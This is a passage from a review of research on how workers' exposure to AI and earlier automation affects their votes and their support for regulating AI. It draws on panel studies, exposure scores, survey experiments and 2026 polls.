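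The study's closest measure of attitudes to regulation is a set of questions about the state's role in the economy, such as whether the government has a duty to provide jobs. Graduates became less supportive of state intervention when their industry digitalised. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since people who want the state to do less in general may also want fewer AI rules. But the questions concern jobs and economic problems, not the safety or use of a technology. Workers without qualifications also became less supportive of state intervention, although they had lost pay, so the shift was not limited to those who gained. The researchers describe these data as poorly suited to tracing attitudes, because the surveys asked such questions in only a few years. They add that studies of more specific policies might reach different conclusions from studies of party support.

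The study leaves out students, people who never entered the workforce and most people without a job. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that workers who cannot find another job, and young people who struggle to get a first one, might react more negatively. They judged these groups too small to make much difference in Britain at the time. That judgement would be riskier for AI, because the people it has most clearly harmed so far may be young people whom firms did not hire.

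AI may also benefit different workers than computers did. Computers took over routine tasks and made graduates more productive, so educated workers were more likely to gain. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, so some of the graduates who gained from computers could lose from AI. If so, a repeat of the British study might show them turning against the government.

### Regions where new jobs replaced old ones

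Technology affects elections through individual workers' reactions and also by changing who lives and works in a place. Kurer and Schöll (2021), in *How Technological Change Affects Regional Electorates*, studied West German regions using detailed employment data and instruments like those in the trade studies. Regions that adopted more robots or invested more in computing lost factory jobs and routine jobs, but they gained even more jobs in services and in non-routine work that requires thinking. People trained for such work tend to hold progressive values, and progressive parties won a larger share of the vote in these regions.

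A region's vote can move in the opposite direction from the votes of workers whom machines threaten. Suppose a town has 400 factory workers, 30 percent of whom vote for progressive parties, and 600 service workers, 50 percent of whom do. Progressive parties get 420 of 1,000 votes, or 42 percent. After robots arrive, the town has 300 factory workers and 800 service workers. The remaining factory workers are angry, and only 25 percent of them now vote for progressive parties, while the share among service workers is still 50 percent. Progressive parties get 475 of 1,100 votes, or 43 percent.

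In the published version of *How technological change affects regional voting patterns* (2024), Schöll and Kurer conclude that this change in the workforce outweighs the direct political effect of replacing workers. They think regions that adopt new technology are unlikely to become strongholds of authoritarian populism. Anelli and colleagues explain how this can be consistent with their own results, in which regional averages hid clear signs of distress among individuals because winners and losers live in the same places.

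Digitalisation helped the Conservatives in Britain and progressive parties in West Germany, and both results can be true because the studies covered different groups. The British study followed people who stayed in one industry, while the German one counted everybody in a region, including newcomers to growing occupations. Workers who gain from technology may become a little more conservative than they were, while the region as a whole becomes more progressive because it has more office workers and fewer factory workers.

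AI may not affect regions in the same way as earlier technology. The German result depended on growth in office and professional jobs, many of which are now among the most exposed to AI. If firms hire fewer people for these jobs, regions that adopt AI quickly could lose the progressive voters whom earlier technology brought in. That would depend on whether graduates who miss out on these jobs leave, and on how they vote if they stay.

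## Studies linking AI exposure to votes

Researchers have begun to study how AI affects voting, as they did earlier with robots and computers, and they disagree even about the direction of the effect. One study finds that Europeans in AI-exposed occupations avoid the populist right, and another finds that they lean towards it. In the United States, places with more AI work tend to vote Democratic, though AI may not be the reason.

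### Opposite results in Europe

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) predicts that exposure to AI weakens support for redistribution and for the parties that promise it. Although many people fear that AI will destroy jobs, workers in highly exposed occupations tend to expect it to make them more productive and better paid. Lall reasons that people who expect a higher income, without a matching rise in the risk of unemployment, need benefits less and have more to lose from the taxes that fund them.

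Lall tested this in Western Europe with observational data and an experiment. People in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution, the left and the populist right less, and the mainstream right more. The result for the populist right fits the argument because many of these parties have become more favourable to the welfare state.

These workers resemble the ordinary winners in Britain, who became slightly more Conservative as their industries digitalised. This roughly fits the hypothesis about retained workers, but Lall measured views on parties and redistribution rather than AI regulation, and a worker who wants lower benefits may still want a person to check the software that rates her.

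Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses three rounds of the European Social Survey between 2016 and 2022, covering 26 countries. The survey interviews a new sample of people about every two years. Padilla scored each occupation by how much its tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. For example, a clerical job that consists largely of sorting documents scores high if patents describe software that does this. Workers in occupations with higher scores were more likely to support radical-right parties.

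Padilla then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things passes through a third. It pointed to two channels, declining trust in politics and misattribution, meaning that workers blamed migration for insecurity that came from technology. This kind of analysis is fragile because the causation can run the other way. For example, a voter may distrust politicians because she already listens to a radical-right party.

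A bigger problem is that Padilla's interviews ended before ChatGPT appeared, so a clerk with a high score in 2018 had almost certainly never used generative AI, the software the hypothesis is about. Something else made her more likely to vote for the radical right, perhaps older software, a general sense that office work was in decline, or another feature of high-scoring jobs.

### What workers expect for themselves

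Some surveys ask people whether they expect to gain or lose from AI instead of relying on an exposure score. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 10 percent of British workers expected to be AI winners and 24 percent expected to be losers. These expectations were related to occupational exposure scores, but also to education, gender, age and sector, and the scores could not explain the political differences.

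The expected winners and losers showed similar support for redistribution but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training. Their similar support for redistribution fits poorly with Lall's explanation that people want less redistribution because they expect to gain from AI. Lall's finding and this one could both hold if exposed workers differ from others for reasons unrelated to their hopes about AI, but then Lall's explanation would be wrong.

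*Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) examines graduates, who were expected to gain from technology. It uses data on 23,420 people who were working or wanted to work, from an OECD survey of 27 countries in October and November 2022. Respondents rated how likely a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was to replace their job within five years. Graduates who thought this likely were more inclined to vote for right-wing populists and less inclined to vote for the left.

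Knotz expected views on social policy to explain much of this, because people who fear replacement tend to prefer benefits to training, as do many populist parties. But those views explained only a small part. Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian, which would match what Kurer found among routine workers. People who already like populist parties may also be gloomier about their prospects, though, and a single survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

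Hopeful and fearful graduates often work in the same occupations, which could reconcile Lall's findings with Knotz's and perhaps Padilla's. Suppose people who expect to gain from AI become 5 points more likely to support the mainstream right, and people who expect to lose become 5 points more likely to support the radical right. In an occupation where 40 percent expect to gain and 10 percent expect to lose, support rises by 2 points for the mainstream right and half a point for the radical right. If 10 percent expect to gain and 40 percent expect to lose, these increases are reversed. People with the same expectations react the same way in both cases, but a researcher who has only the occupation's AI exposure score would report opposite effects of AI.

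### AI jobs and votes in American counties

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied 2,715 American counties. They measured the change in the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills and compared it with the change in votes between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. In counties where the AI share rose by one standard deviation more (about 0.1 percentage points), the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 points more. The estimate adjusts for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and union strength, and compares counties within the same congressional district. As a check, they also looked for an effect between 2016 and 2020, when few firms had adopted AI, and found none.

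They propose two explanations. The first is that AI brought investment and jobs, and voters rewarded President Joe Biden's party. This should matter most in Republican strongholds, where the gain was about 5 points. In survey data, moderates accounted for most of the rise in approval of Biden. The second is that AI jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic. In Democratic strongholds, the gain was about 2 points and the share of graduates in the population rose.

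An effect this large is hard to believe. In a county with 5,000 vacancies and 40,000 voters, 0.1 points of vacancies is five job advertisements, and 3.4 points of the vote is 1,360 votes. Even the surge in Chinese imports moved presidential votes by only about one point. The advertisements are probably a proxy for a broader change, such as general growth in professional work.

Antoniades and colleagues used the change in AI vacancies inside each county, so a county that was booming for some other reason could have advertised more AI jobs as a result. The trade studies were less open to this problem because they relied on nationwide growth in imports. The researchers argue that nobody foresaw ChatGPT's release, and that their estimate held up in a test of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn it.

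Their measure also picks out an unusual group of winners. Firms that advertise for AI skills want people who can build or manage AI systems, whereas the insurance adjuster uses software that somebody else built. If a county prospers because of new engineers, her opinion of AI rules may not change.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, maps exposure across the United States with a different measure. It uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, counts tasks that Claude completes with little human input twice as heavily as tasks that people work on with it, and weights the results by each county's occupations. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 hold 75 percent of the 100 counties' population. Among the states that decided the 2024 election, Arizona and Georgia were highly exposed,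 while Nevada was the least exposed state in the country.

Muro and his co-authors say that this is a correlation that reflects where educated people work. They still treat exposure as a reason for anxiety, and suggest that Democratic counties could become home to some of the angriest voters of the AI era. Antoniades and colleagues see prosperity in much the same places. A map of exposure cannot show whether voters in Seattle have prosperity to protect from regulation, as Antoniades and colleagues' account implies, or a reason to demand regulation, as Muro and his co-authors' account implies.

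### Party and the use of AI at work

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, studied individual workers using the Gallup Workforce Panel, a large repeated survey of American employees. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week.

The partisan gap in frequent AI use has little to do with politics. In the 2024 and 2025 data, which cover 17,369 workers, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI often. But 57 percent of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the Republicans, and graduates use AI more. Adjusting for education cut the gap to 0.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. When Bloom and Makridis also adjusted for occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI often. Democrats also had higher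 average AI exposure scores, but that difference disappeared after adjusting for education and industry.

Workers choose their occupations long before AI reaches them, so any study that relates exposure to votes may pick up political differences that already existed. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), from a Washington research group, shows that the most exposed American workers are better paid and more likely to have degrees. A lawyer with a high exposure score was probably already a well-paid graduate with settled political views in 2015. Studies can adjust for her education and income, but not for whatever made her want to be a lawyer. Gallego and colleagues partly solved this problem by following the same people over time. Padilla used the European Social Survey, which doesn't re-interview people, and so could not do this. The problem should affect Lall's experiment less than his observational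 results.

Fear of losing a job followed a different pattern from AI use. Through 2025, about 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought that technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could be due to chance. By the first quarter of 2026, the parties differed by 4.2 points, and Bloom and Makridis could not attribute the gap to education or type of job. A May 2026 poll suggests that Democrats were more worried. Axios (2026) reported that 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, and that Republicans were more likely to have become more favorable toward AI over the past year.

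Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs may have started taking their views on AI from politicians they trust, as Ansolabehere and Aviña think voters did with trade. One quarter's figures are weak evidence for this, but if the gap between the parties lasts, a worker's party could become a better predictor of her opinion of AI rules than her experience with AI.

### How two scores can classify the same actuary

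*From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) ranks occupations by AI exposure with a widely used score from Felten, Raj and Seamans, which is based on how much of the work AI applications can also do. Education managers are the most exposed, at 1.461, and fitness instructors the least, at −2.670. The group that includes mathematicians, statisticians and actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, ranks sixth, at 1.374.

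Another popular set of scores, by Eloundou and colleagues, is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. The strictest version, alpha, counts only tasks that the model could speed up this much by itself. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), actuaries score zero on alpha because their tasks need software built around the model.

Bloom and Makridis used a version called beta, which gives half weight to tasks that need additional software. Suppose an actuary has 20 tasks and 12 of them would go twice as fast with such software. Her alpha is 0 and her beta is 0.5 × 12 ÷ 20 = 0.3. A third version, gamma, gives those tasks full weight, so her gamma is 0.6.

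Actuaries are among the most exposed workers in the economy on the score from Felten, Raj and Seamans, but they fall in the unexposed comparison group on alpha. If AI raises an actuary's pay and she starts to vote for the mainstream right, her vote counts as evidence that exposure moves people to the right in a study that uses the first measure, and as evidence against it in a study that uses alpha.

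The scores agree better than that across all occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model score and the Felten score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nearly a third of the variation in one score is still unexplained by the other. Agreement with actual behaviour is weaker, with *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reporting a correlation of 0.64 between the benchmark from Eloundou and colleagues and Anthropic's data on observed use in 756 occupations.

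Scores for earlier technologies measure something different from exposure to AI. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a score for generative AI correlates at −0.47 with a patent-based score for robots and at −0.58 with a well-known estimate of which jobs machines could automate. The occupations most exposed to AI are often those that robots affected little, so the finding that robots helped the radical right cannot be assumed to apply to them. Patents also cover AI that reads scans or steers equipment, so Padilla's patent-based AI score may identify a rather different set of workers from a score based on chatbots.

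Inglese shows how much the choice of exposure score can matter. Using a British panel that ran from 2017 to 2024, he followed people who were students before ChatGPT's release, so his study is one of the few to cover people AI may have kept from entering an occupation. He estimated which occupations graduates in each of 18 fields usually enter, how exposed those occupations are to AI, and how vacancies in them changed. He ran the analysis with each of three exposure scores.

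With one exposure score, students became 1 point more likely to support Labour for each standard deviation of exposure in their field, a statistically clear effect. With another, they became 1.2 points less likely, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Support for redistribution rose slightly with two of the scores and hardly at all with the third. No score produced a clear change in support for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Inglese interprets the results as graduates with worsening prospects moving somewhat to the left, the opposite of what Knotz found among graduates who feared replacement.

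Even an exposure score that everyone agreed on would not separate winners from losers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the same technology can replace workers in one firm and assist them in another, depending on how each divides up tasks. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, but a score calculated beforehand would have shown only that machines could count money. An insurer could use the same AI model to dismiss half its actuaries or to sell pensions to twice as many clients. Muro and colleagues try to account for this difference by giving extra weight to automation, but the data they use describe what people ask a chatbot to do, not what employers do next.

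### Dates, parties and incumbents

Most of the European evidence predates widespread use of AI. Knotz's survey ended just before ChatGPT was released. Even in the second quarter of 2024, only 13.2 percent of Democrats and 9.6 percent of Republicans in the Gallup panel used AI at work at least a few times a week. Associations in data from before 2023 can therefore reflect expectations about technology, but hardly any gains from generative AI, such as raises.

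Similar reactions also lead to different votes in different party systems. An anxious office worker in France can choose between a radical-right party, several left-wing parties and the mainstream right. An American usually chooses between two parties, and both contain people who want to restrict AI. Support for the "populist right" means different things in different countries. Lall's argument depends on these parties favouring welfare, but their commitment to it varies.

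Who is in office also matters. During the years Padilla studied, Hungary and Poland had governments that many scholars place on the populist or radical right. An analysis that includes those countries and classifies their governing parties that way would count a satisfied office worker who votes to keep the government as a radical-right voter. In Antoniades and colleagues' data, the president was a Democrat, so an influx of graduates and gratitude for a good local economy both helped the Democrats. Under a Republican president, the graduates would still help the Democrats but the gratitude would help the Republicans, so the same AI boom could have a much smaller effect on the vote, or none.

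## Survey experiments on AI, jobs and regulation

Experimenters avoid the problems with exposure scores by randomly assigning what each participant reads, watches or does and comparing the groups' opinions. But reading about an invented firm for two minutes is a weak substitute for getting a raise, and most of the effects experimenters have found are small.

### Job losses with and without profits

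Sacchi and Buzzelli came closest to testing the hypothesis, because they asked people how strictly governments should regulate workplace AI in scenarios where different people benefit from it. The scenarios varied AI's effects on jobs and firms' profits. They surveyed 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries, starting in 2024. Respondents wanted the strictest rules when firms cut jobs without making extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI created new jobs as well.

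In the hypothetical insurance office, the insurer replaces its twelve clerks with software. The software might cost as much as the clerks did, it might increase the insurer's profits, or the insurer might hire twelve people to supervise it. Sacchi and Buzzelli's respondents objected most in the first case, where nobody gained. Voters who resent owners for keeping the gains should have objected most in the second. The respondents may have thought that a profitable firm can at least pay its remaining staff and its taxes, or that job losses need some justification. Profits for owners seem to have slightly reduced the demand for regulation.

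None of the survey scenarios gives a raise to workers who keep their jobs. The answers show that voters care about the number of jobs, but cannot show what happens to the adjusters' opinions when their pay rises by 8 percent.

Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than respondents on the right, but the scenario mattered more than ideology. Radical-right voters were as sensitive to what AI did to jobs as anyone else. So when Sacchi and Buzzelli did their fieldwork, parties had not yet shaped voters' views of AI in the way Ansolabehere and Aviña think they shaped views of trade. That may have changed, since by early 2026 American Democrats and Republicans had begun to differ in how much they feared losing work to AI.

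Majorities in all 11 countries also supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, ranging from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. Such an authority could supervise employers, developers or both, so it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of their jobs or the safety of advanced systems.

### Raises, prices and fairness

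In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues varied the pay of workers who benefit from a new technology. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States read about a manufacturer introducing new computer-based technology. A sixth read only about the costs, in the words of an employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs. Another sixth read a vague account of costs and benefits. The rest saw four tables of figures that varied at random.

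In the American version, the firm started with 200 specialists on $100,000 a year and 200 assembly workers on $30,000. In the average table, it hired 67 more specialists and raised specialists' pay by 38 percent. It also dismissed 100 assembly workers, cut the pay of the others by 25 percent and lowered its prices by 21 percent.

Respondents rated the fairness of the firm's decision from 1 to 5, and prices affected their ratings most. The average rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it did not change. People also thought the decision fairer when the firm kept more assembly workers or hired more specialists, and less fair when it cut assembly workers' pay more deeply. The size of the specialists' raise made no difference.

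Every table gave the specialists a raise, so this result may not mean that voters are indifferent to what the winners earn. In the British version, the specialists' pay rose from £60,000 to either £75,000 or £90,000. The tables did not mention owners' profits. Magistro and colleagues also never let the assembly workers gain, explaining that this would have required different kinds of jobs and many more scenarios.

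After judging the firm, respondents gave their views on eight government policies, including retraining, basic income and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Retraining was the most popular. Support for each policy was almost the same whether people had read about costs alone or about costs and benefits. Those who read the vague account rated the firm's decision 0.45 points fairer than those who read only about costs, but their support for the automation tax was 0.035 points lower on the five-point scale, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.13 points. People can evidently accept a firm's decision as fair and still want the government to tax the firm for it.

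The people who saw tables answered the policy questions only once, after the fourth table, so the experiment cannot show whether a bigger raise for specialists or a bigger price cut would have changed support for the tax. Respondents whose own jobs were easy to automate reacted to the information much like other respondents, which is evidence against a simple self-interest explanation.

Political rhetoric may connect a sense of unfairness to policy preferences. In a British experiment that Magistro and colleagues cite, Jeffrey (2021) found that politicised language about automation and inequality made people see the inequality as unfair, which in turn raised their support for redistribution.

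In a later experiment, reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to weigh changes in jobs and prices caused by either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad). Again, prices mattered: in every scenario, price changes affected people's answers at least as much as job changes did. Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. Voters may therefore be less likely to punish politicians for jobs lost to AI than they were for jobs lost to Chinese imports.

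These results raise the possibility that customers, rather than retained workers, will be the largest group with something to lose from regulation. If AI halved the price of home insurance, the eighteen adjusters, the twelve clerks and millions of other customers would benefit, and a law that raised the price again could be unpopular with all of them. The hypothesis concerns concentrated gains, whereas lower prices spread the gains among everyone who buys insurance.

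### Threats to the respondent's own job

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs, and compared their views on regulation with those of a placebo group. They expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose type of job it concerned. The effects were modest on average, but people who knew more about technology reacted strongly, and in the expected way, to the news about AI.

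The workers who know most about AI are often the ones who use it, so bad news could most influence the retained workers who should be content if the hypothesis is right. This is a guess, because Heinrich and Witko could not assign knowledge at random, and people who follow technology closely may also follow politics closely and have firmer views on what governments can do.

In 2025, Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for traditional redistribution. They discuss the experiment as a study of threats to people's own jobs, so support for restrictions presumably rose.

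In a Spanish experiment by Gallego, Kuo and others (2022), information about the risks of technology similarly raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. However, Zhang (2022) found in a series of experiments that information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. A video of software doing one's own work may be more persuasive than a statistic about jobs in general.

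Managers can act on such fears without waiting for a law. In November 2025, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three videos, all roughly two minutes long. One covered research on how AI raises productivity, another research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then described their plans for their own teams.

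Managers who saw the displacement video became much less willing to adopt AI or to argue for it at work, even though more than 70 percent of managers had felt positive about AI beforehand and only 13 percent had expected it mainly to displace labour. About two-thirds of those who saw the video scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no effect on average, probably because most managers already believed AI was useful.

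The displacement video also made managers plan for fewer staff. About 58 percent of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average on hiring and staffing, and the drop was largest among managers who had intended to recruit. So fear of AI could keep a graduate from getting her first job even in a team where AI does none of the work. Merritt and colleagues did not ask about regulation. A manager who limits AI in her own team might want a law that makes her competitors do the same, or might see no need for one.

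### Using AI and working under it

The hypothesis is about people who use AI and like what it does for them. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) created that experience in an experiment. In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult document. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT, told the other half not to, and promised a bonus to the best performers in each group.

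People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to agree that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products do more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of AI. Their fear of losing their own job did not change. Graduates and non-graduates reacted similarly.

This is the most direct experimental evidence for the hypothesis. A good experience with AI at an office task made people less willing to restrict it. It also made them less worried about a danger unrelated to office work, which gives some support to the doubtful last step of the hypothesis, that experience with AI at work affects views on the safety of advanced AI. An adjuster who finds the software helpful with her letters may come to think that people who warn about AI are exaggerating.

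If a third of voters had such an experience and support for limits fell by 10 points among them, overall support would fall by only about 3 points. Haslberger and colleagues measured opinions straight after the tasks, and the change may fade. All their participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although only 30 percent used them every week. ChatGPT in 2023 could help with an email but could not take over a day's work, which AI agents can now do.

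The kind of task may explain why these participants relaxed while the workers Anelli and co-authors studied seem to have become more worried. Emails and document summaries are a side task for most people, and Hartley and colleagues found that AI users who get help with writing are less afraid of losing their jobs than those who use AI for programming or design. People probably see help with a side task as a gain but feel threatened when AI does the core of their job. If so, retained workers' opinions could change as AI moves from side tasks to core ones, even if nobody's pay changes.

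The ChatGPT users also placed themselves further left on a political scale and were clearly more supportive of government training for anyone who wants it. Haslberger and colleagues had expected AI use to make people more afraid and therefore more supportive of social policy, but fear did not rise. They suggest instead that people who expect to gain from AI want the government to help those who will not.

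The explanation is less certain than the finding, because Haslberger and colleagues thought of it after registering their predictions and did not test it directly. Men accounted for the whole increase in support for training. Men's support for unemployment benefits also rose, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by the same amount, a split that is hard to explain by concern for others. The left-right question came after the questions on social policy, so some people may have called themselves left-wing to be consistent with their earlier answers.

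Another experiment tested whether working under an AI system changes people's views on AI in government. In February 2023, researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some got a task that paid $3 and others a duller task that paid $1. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of the personnel team had. Workers classified expert comments about the benefits of AI, its harms, or the fashion industry, depending on their group. A few days later, they answered a survey that appeared to come from somebody else.

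Having an algorithm as the boss affected how well people worked, how much time they spent and whether they wanted more work, but it had no detectable effect on their support for using AI to make public-policy decisions. The comments they classified did change that support, even when the comments contradicted their earlier views, and the change lasted for days.

In this experiment, some people earned more money because of an AI system's decision, but their political views did not shift in AI's favor. However, the difference was only two dollars, far less than an 8 percent raise, and people can support AI in government without opposing rules for AI. The result mainly casts doubt on the idea that personal experience with AI shapes political opinions about it. It suggests that what workers read about AI may influence them more than their own experience with it.

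### Safety or innovation

Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey chose safety-first proposals over innovation-first ones by 12 points. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, which respondents were asked about separately. They wanted governments rather than companies to be in charge in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Voters may accept that employers write many of the rules for AI at work but want those rules to be cautious.

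The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak to distinguish from zero in China. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so most seemed to want some regulation, whatever its form.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared groups of respondents, though they could not assign people to these groups at random. Occupation was not significantly associated with general support for regulating AI, while people with more education and higher incomes supported it more. Respondents they call elites, who have high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but preferred government control to company control more strongly.

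Those professionals are the respondents most similar to the adjusters. They did not oppose regulation, but they wanted it to be less cautious. If more workers came to resemble them, support for strict safety requirements would fall, but a poll that asked only whether AI needs regulating would not show the decline. By contrast, people who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, and many of them presumably work with AI.

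The proposals included no economic downsides to safety, so respondents did not have to choose between a stricter rule and a raise, a cheaper product or a job. The 12-point preference for safety could shrink if they did, and retained workers who have gained from AI are among those who might lose out.

### Speeches and petitions

Most experimenters ask only for opinions, but Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a petition. In the weeks before the November 2024 American election, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a speech by one of three invented politicians, and a control group read none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain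 and promised both. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches.

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed those shares.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene (points) | Willing to sign any petition (points) |
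|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that bringing AI into politics shifts people's preferences but makes them less likely to act. This is true of two of the speeches, which discouraged different people. The optimistic speech mainly discouraged people from signing the petition to protect workers, reducing willingness to sign by 2.3 percentage points from 17 percent, or about a seventh. The balanced speech mainly discouraged people from signing the petition in favour of AI, so it did little harm to the campaign for rules. Opponents of regulation would therefore gain more from confidently promising prosperity than from admitting that nobody knows what will happen.

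People can want politicians to intervene without wanting restrictions. Battiston and colleagues included innovation subsidies among the possible policies, and the optimistic and balanced speeches each raised support for them by more than 3 points. All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, education and tighter constraints on large technology companies. But the optimistic and pessimistic speeches clearly differed in their effects on support for a robot tax.

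None of the effects on policy remained when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. News such as Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government may have drowned out a short speech, as it would outside an experiment.

About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one on Change.org. Many people who favour rules for AI will not spend a minute supporting them, which is consistent with Olson's theory. The researchers could not match the signatures to the speeches, so they could not tell whether any speech changed what people did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one, which asked for protection from AI, and 12 percent the optimistic one, which asked for its promotion.

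The speeches did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues therefore think that people's concern about workers in general, not about themselves, changed what they wanted from government. The experiment with videos of the respondent's own task had a different result. Both results could hold if general talk about AI makes people think about society and a video of their own task makes them think about themselves.

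### Which predictions survive

The evidence supports only a weak version of the prediction that workers who gain from AI will turn against regulating it. Haslberger and colleagues showed that useful help from AI can reduce support for limiting it, but only in one British sample questioned straight after the tasks. Nobody has shown that a raise has the same effect. People who benefit also seem willing to support training for those who do not, so any loss of support would probably be greater for restrictions on AI than for compensation policy.

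The evidence is rather better for the prediction that retained workers will fear being next, at least among people who see a specific threat to their own work or know a lot about technology. These may be the same people who gain from AI today. A retained worker who both gains from AI and feels threatened by it could become more or less willing to regulate it. No experimenter has given participants a real benefit from AI and then a credible warning about the next version to see which has more effect.

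Concern for others fits the widest range of results, including the reactions to new jobs in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey and to the speeches. But voters who care about others may be reassured when AI creates jobs or lowers prices, and then see less need for regulation.

Experimenters have not tested whether workers who keep their jobs prefer rules that protect their own position. A test would need proposals that protect different groups. One might forbid employers to dismiss current staff because of AI, and another might require them to keep hiring trainees. A conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's could test this by adding one attribute to each proposal.

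No experiment described here has randomised how the gains from AI are split between retained workers, owners and the people who lose out, so the hypothesis's central claim has not been tested with the most suitable method. Suppose an insurer saves $2 million a year by replacing twelve clerks with software. Researchers could tell one group of respondents that the remaining staff receive the money as raises, another that shareholders receive it, and another that it pays for the clerks' retraining. They could then ask every group separate questions about workplace AI rules, compensation policy and frontier-safety rules.

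Two other studies use parts of this design. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, a registered experiment, gives one group information about how AI may replace human tasks and another about how it can raise productivity and wages, then measures policy preferences. This would show whether the prospect of higher pay changes what people want from government, but not whether their views change when colleagues or shareholders receive the money instead. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, on the programme of an April 2026 conference, covers 6,000 people in AI-exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy. These workers can judge such scenarios better than the general public, because many of them have already seen who in their own office got a raise.

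## Opinion polls of workers and voters

In the American polls of 2026, the differences between the rules wanted by people who already use AI and by people who don't are mostly small. Polls can't show that AI changed anyone's mind, because pollsters can't randomly assign who gains from it.

Whether workers use AI is also a poor measure of whether they gain from it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults, held between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Among employed people, 44 percent used AI for work, and nearly a third said their job required it. In the insurance office, the eighteen adjusters who got a raise and their thirty colleagues who got a longer queue would all count as users.

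### People who use AI and people who don't

The most reliable comparison is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly selected panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026, while several of the polls below rely on people who volunteer for online surveys. One question was whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

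| AI use in the past month | Too little regulation | About right | Too much | Expect AI to harm jobs | Oppose a data centre nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% | 58% | 64% |
| Once to a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% | 59% | 60% |
| Many times or almost daily | 63% | 29% | 6% | 57% | 60% |

Heavy users were 8 percentage points less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little, but they were also half as likely to say it had done too much. They were more content with things as they were, which is a mild version of what the hypothesis predicts. In a country with few federal rules on AI, people who think the government has done about the right amount have little reason to support a new law, though they may not want to repeal existing ones.

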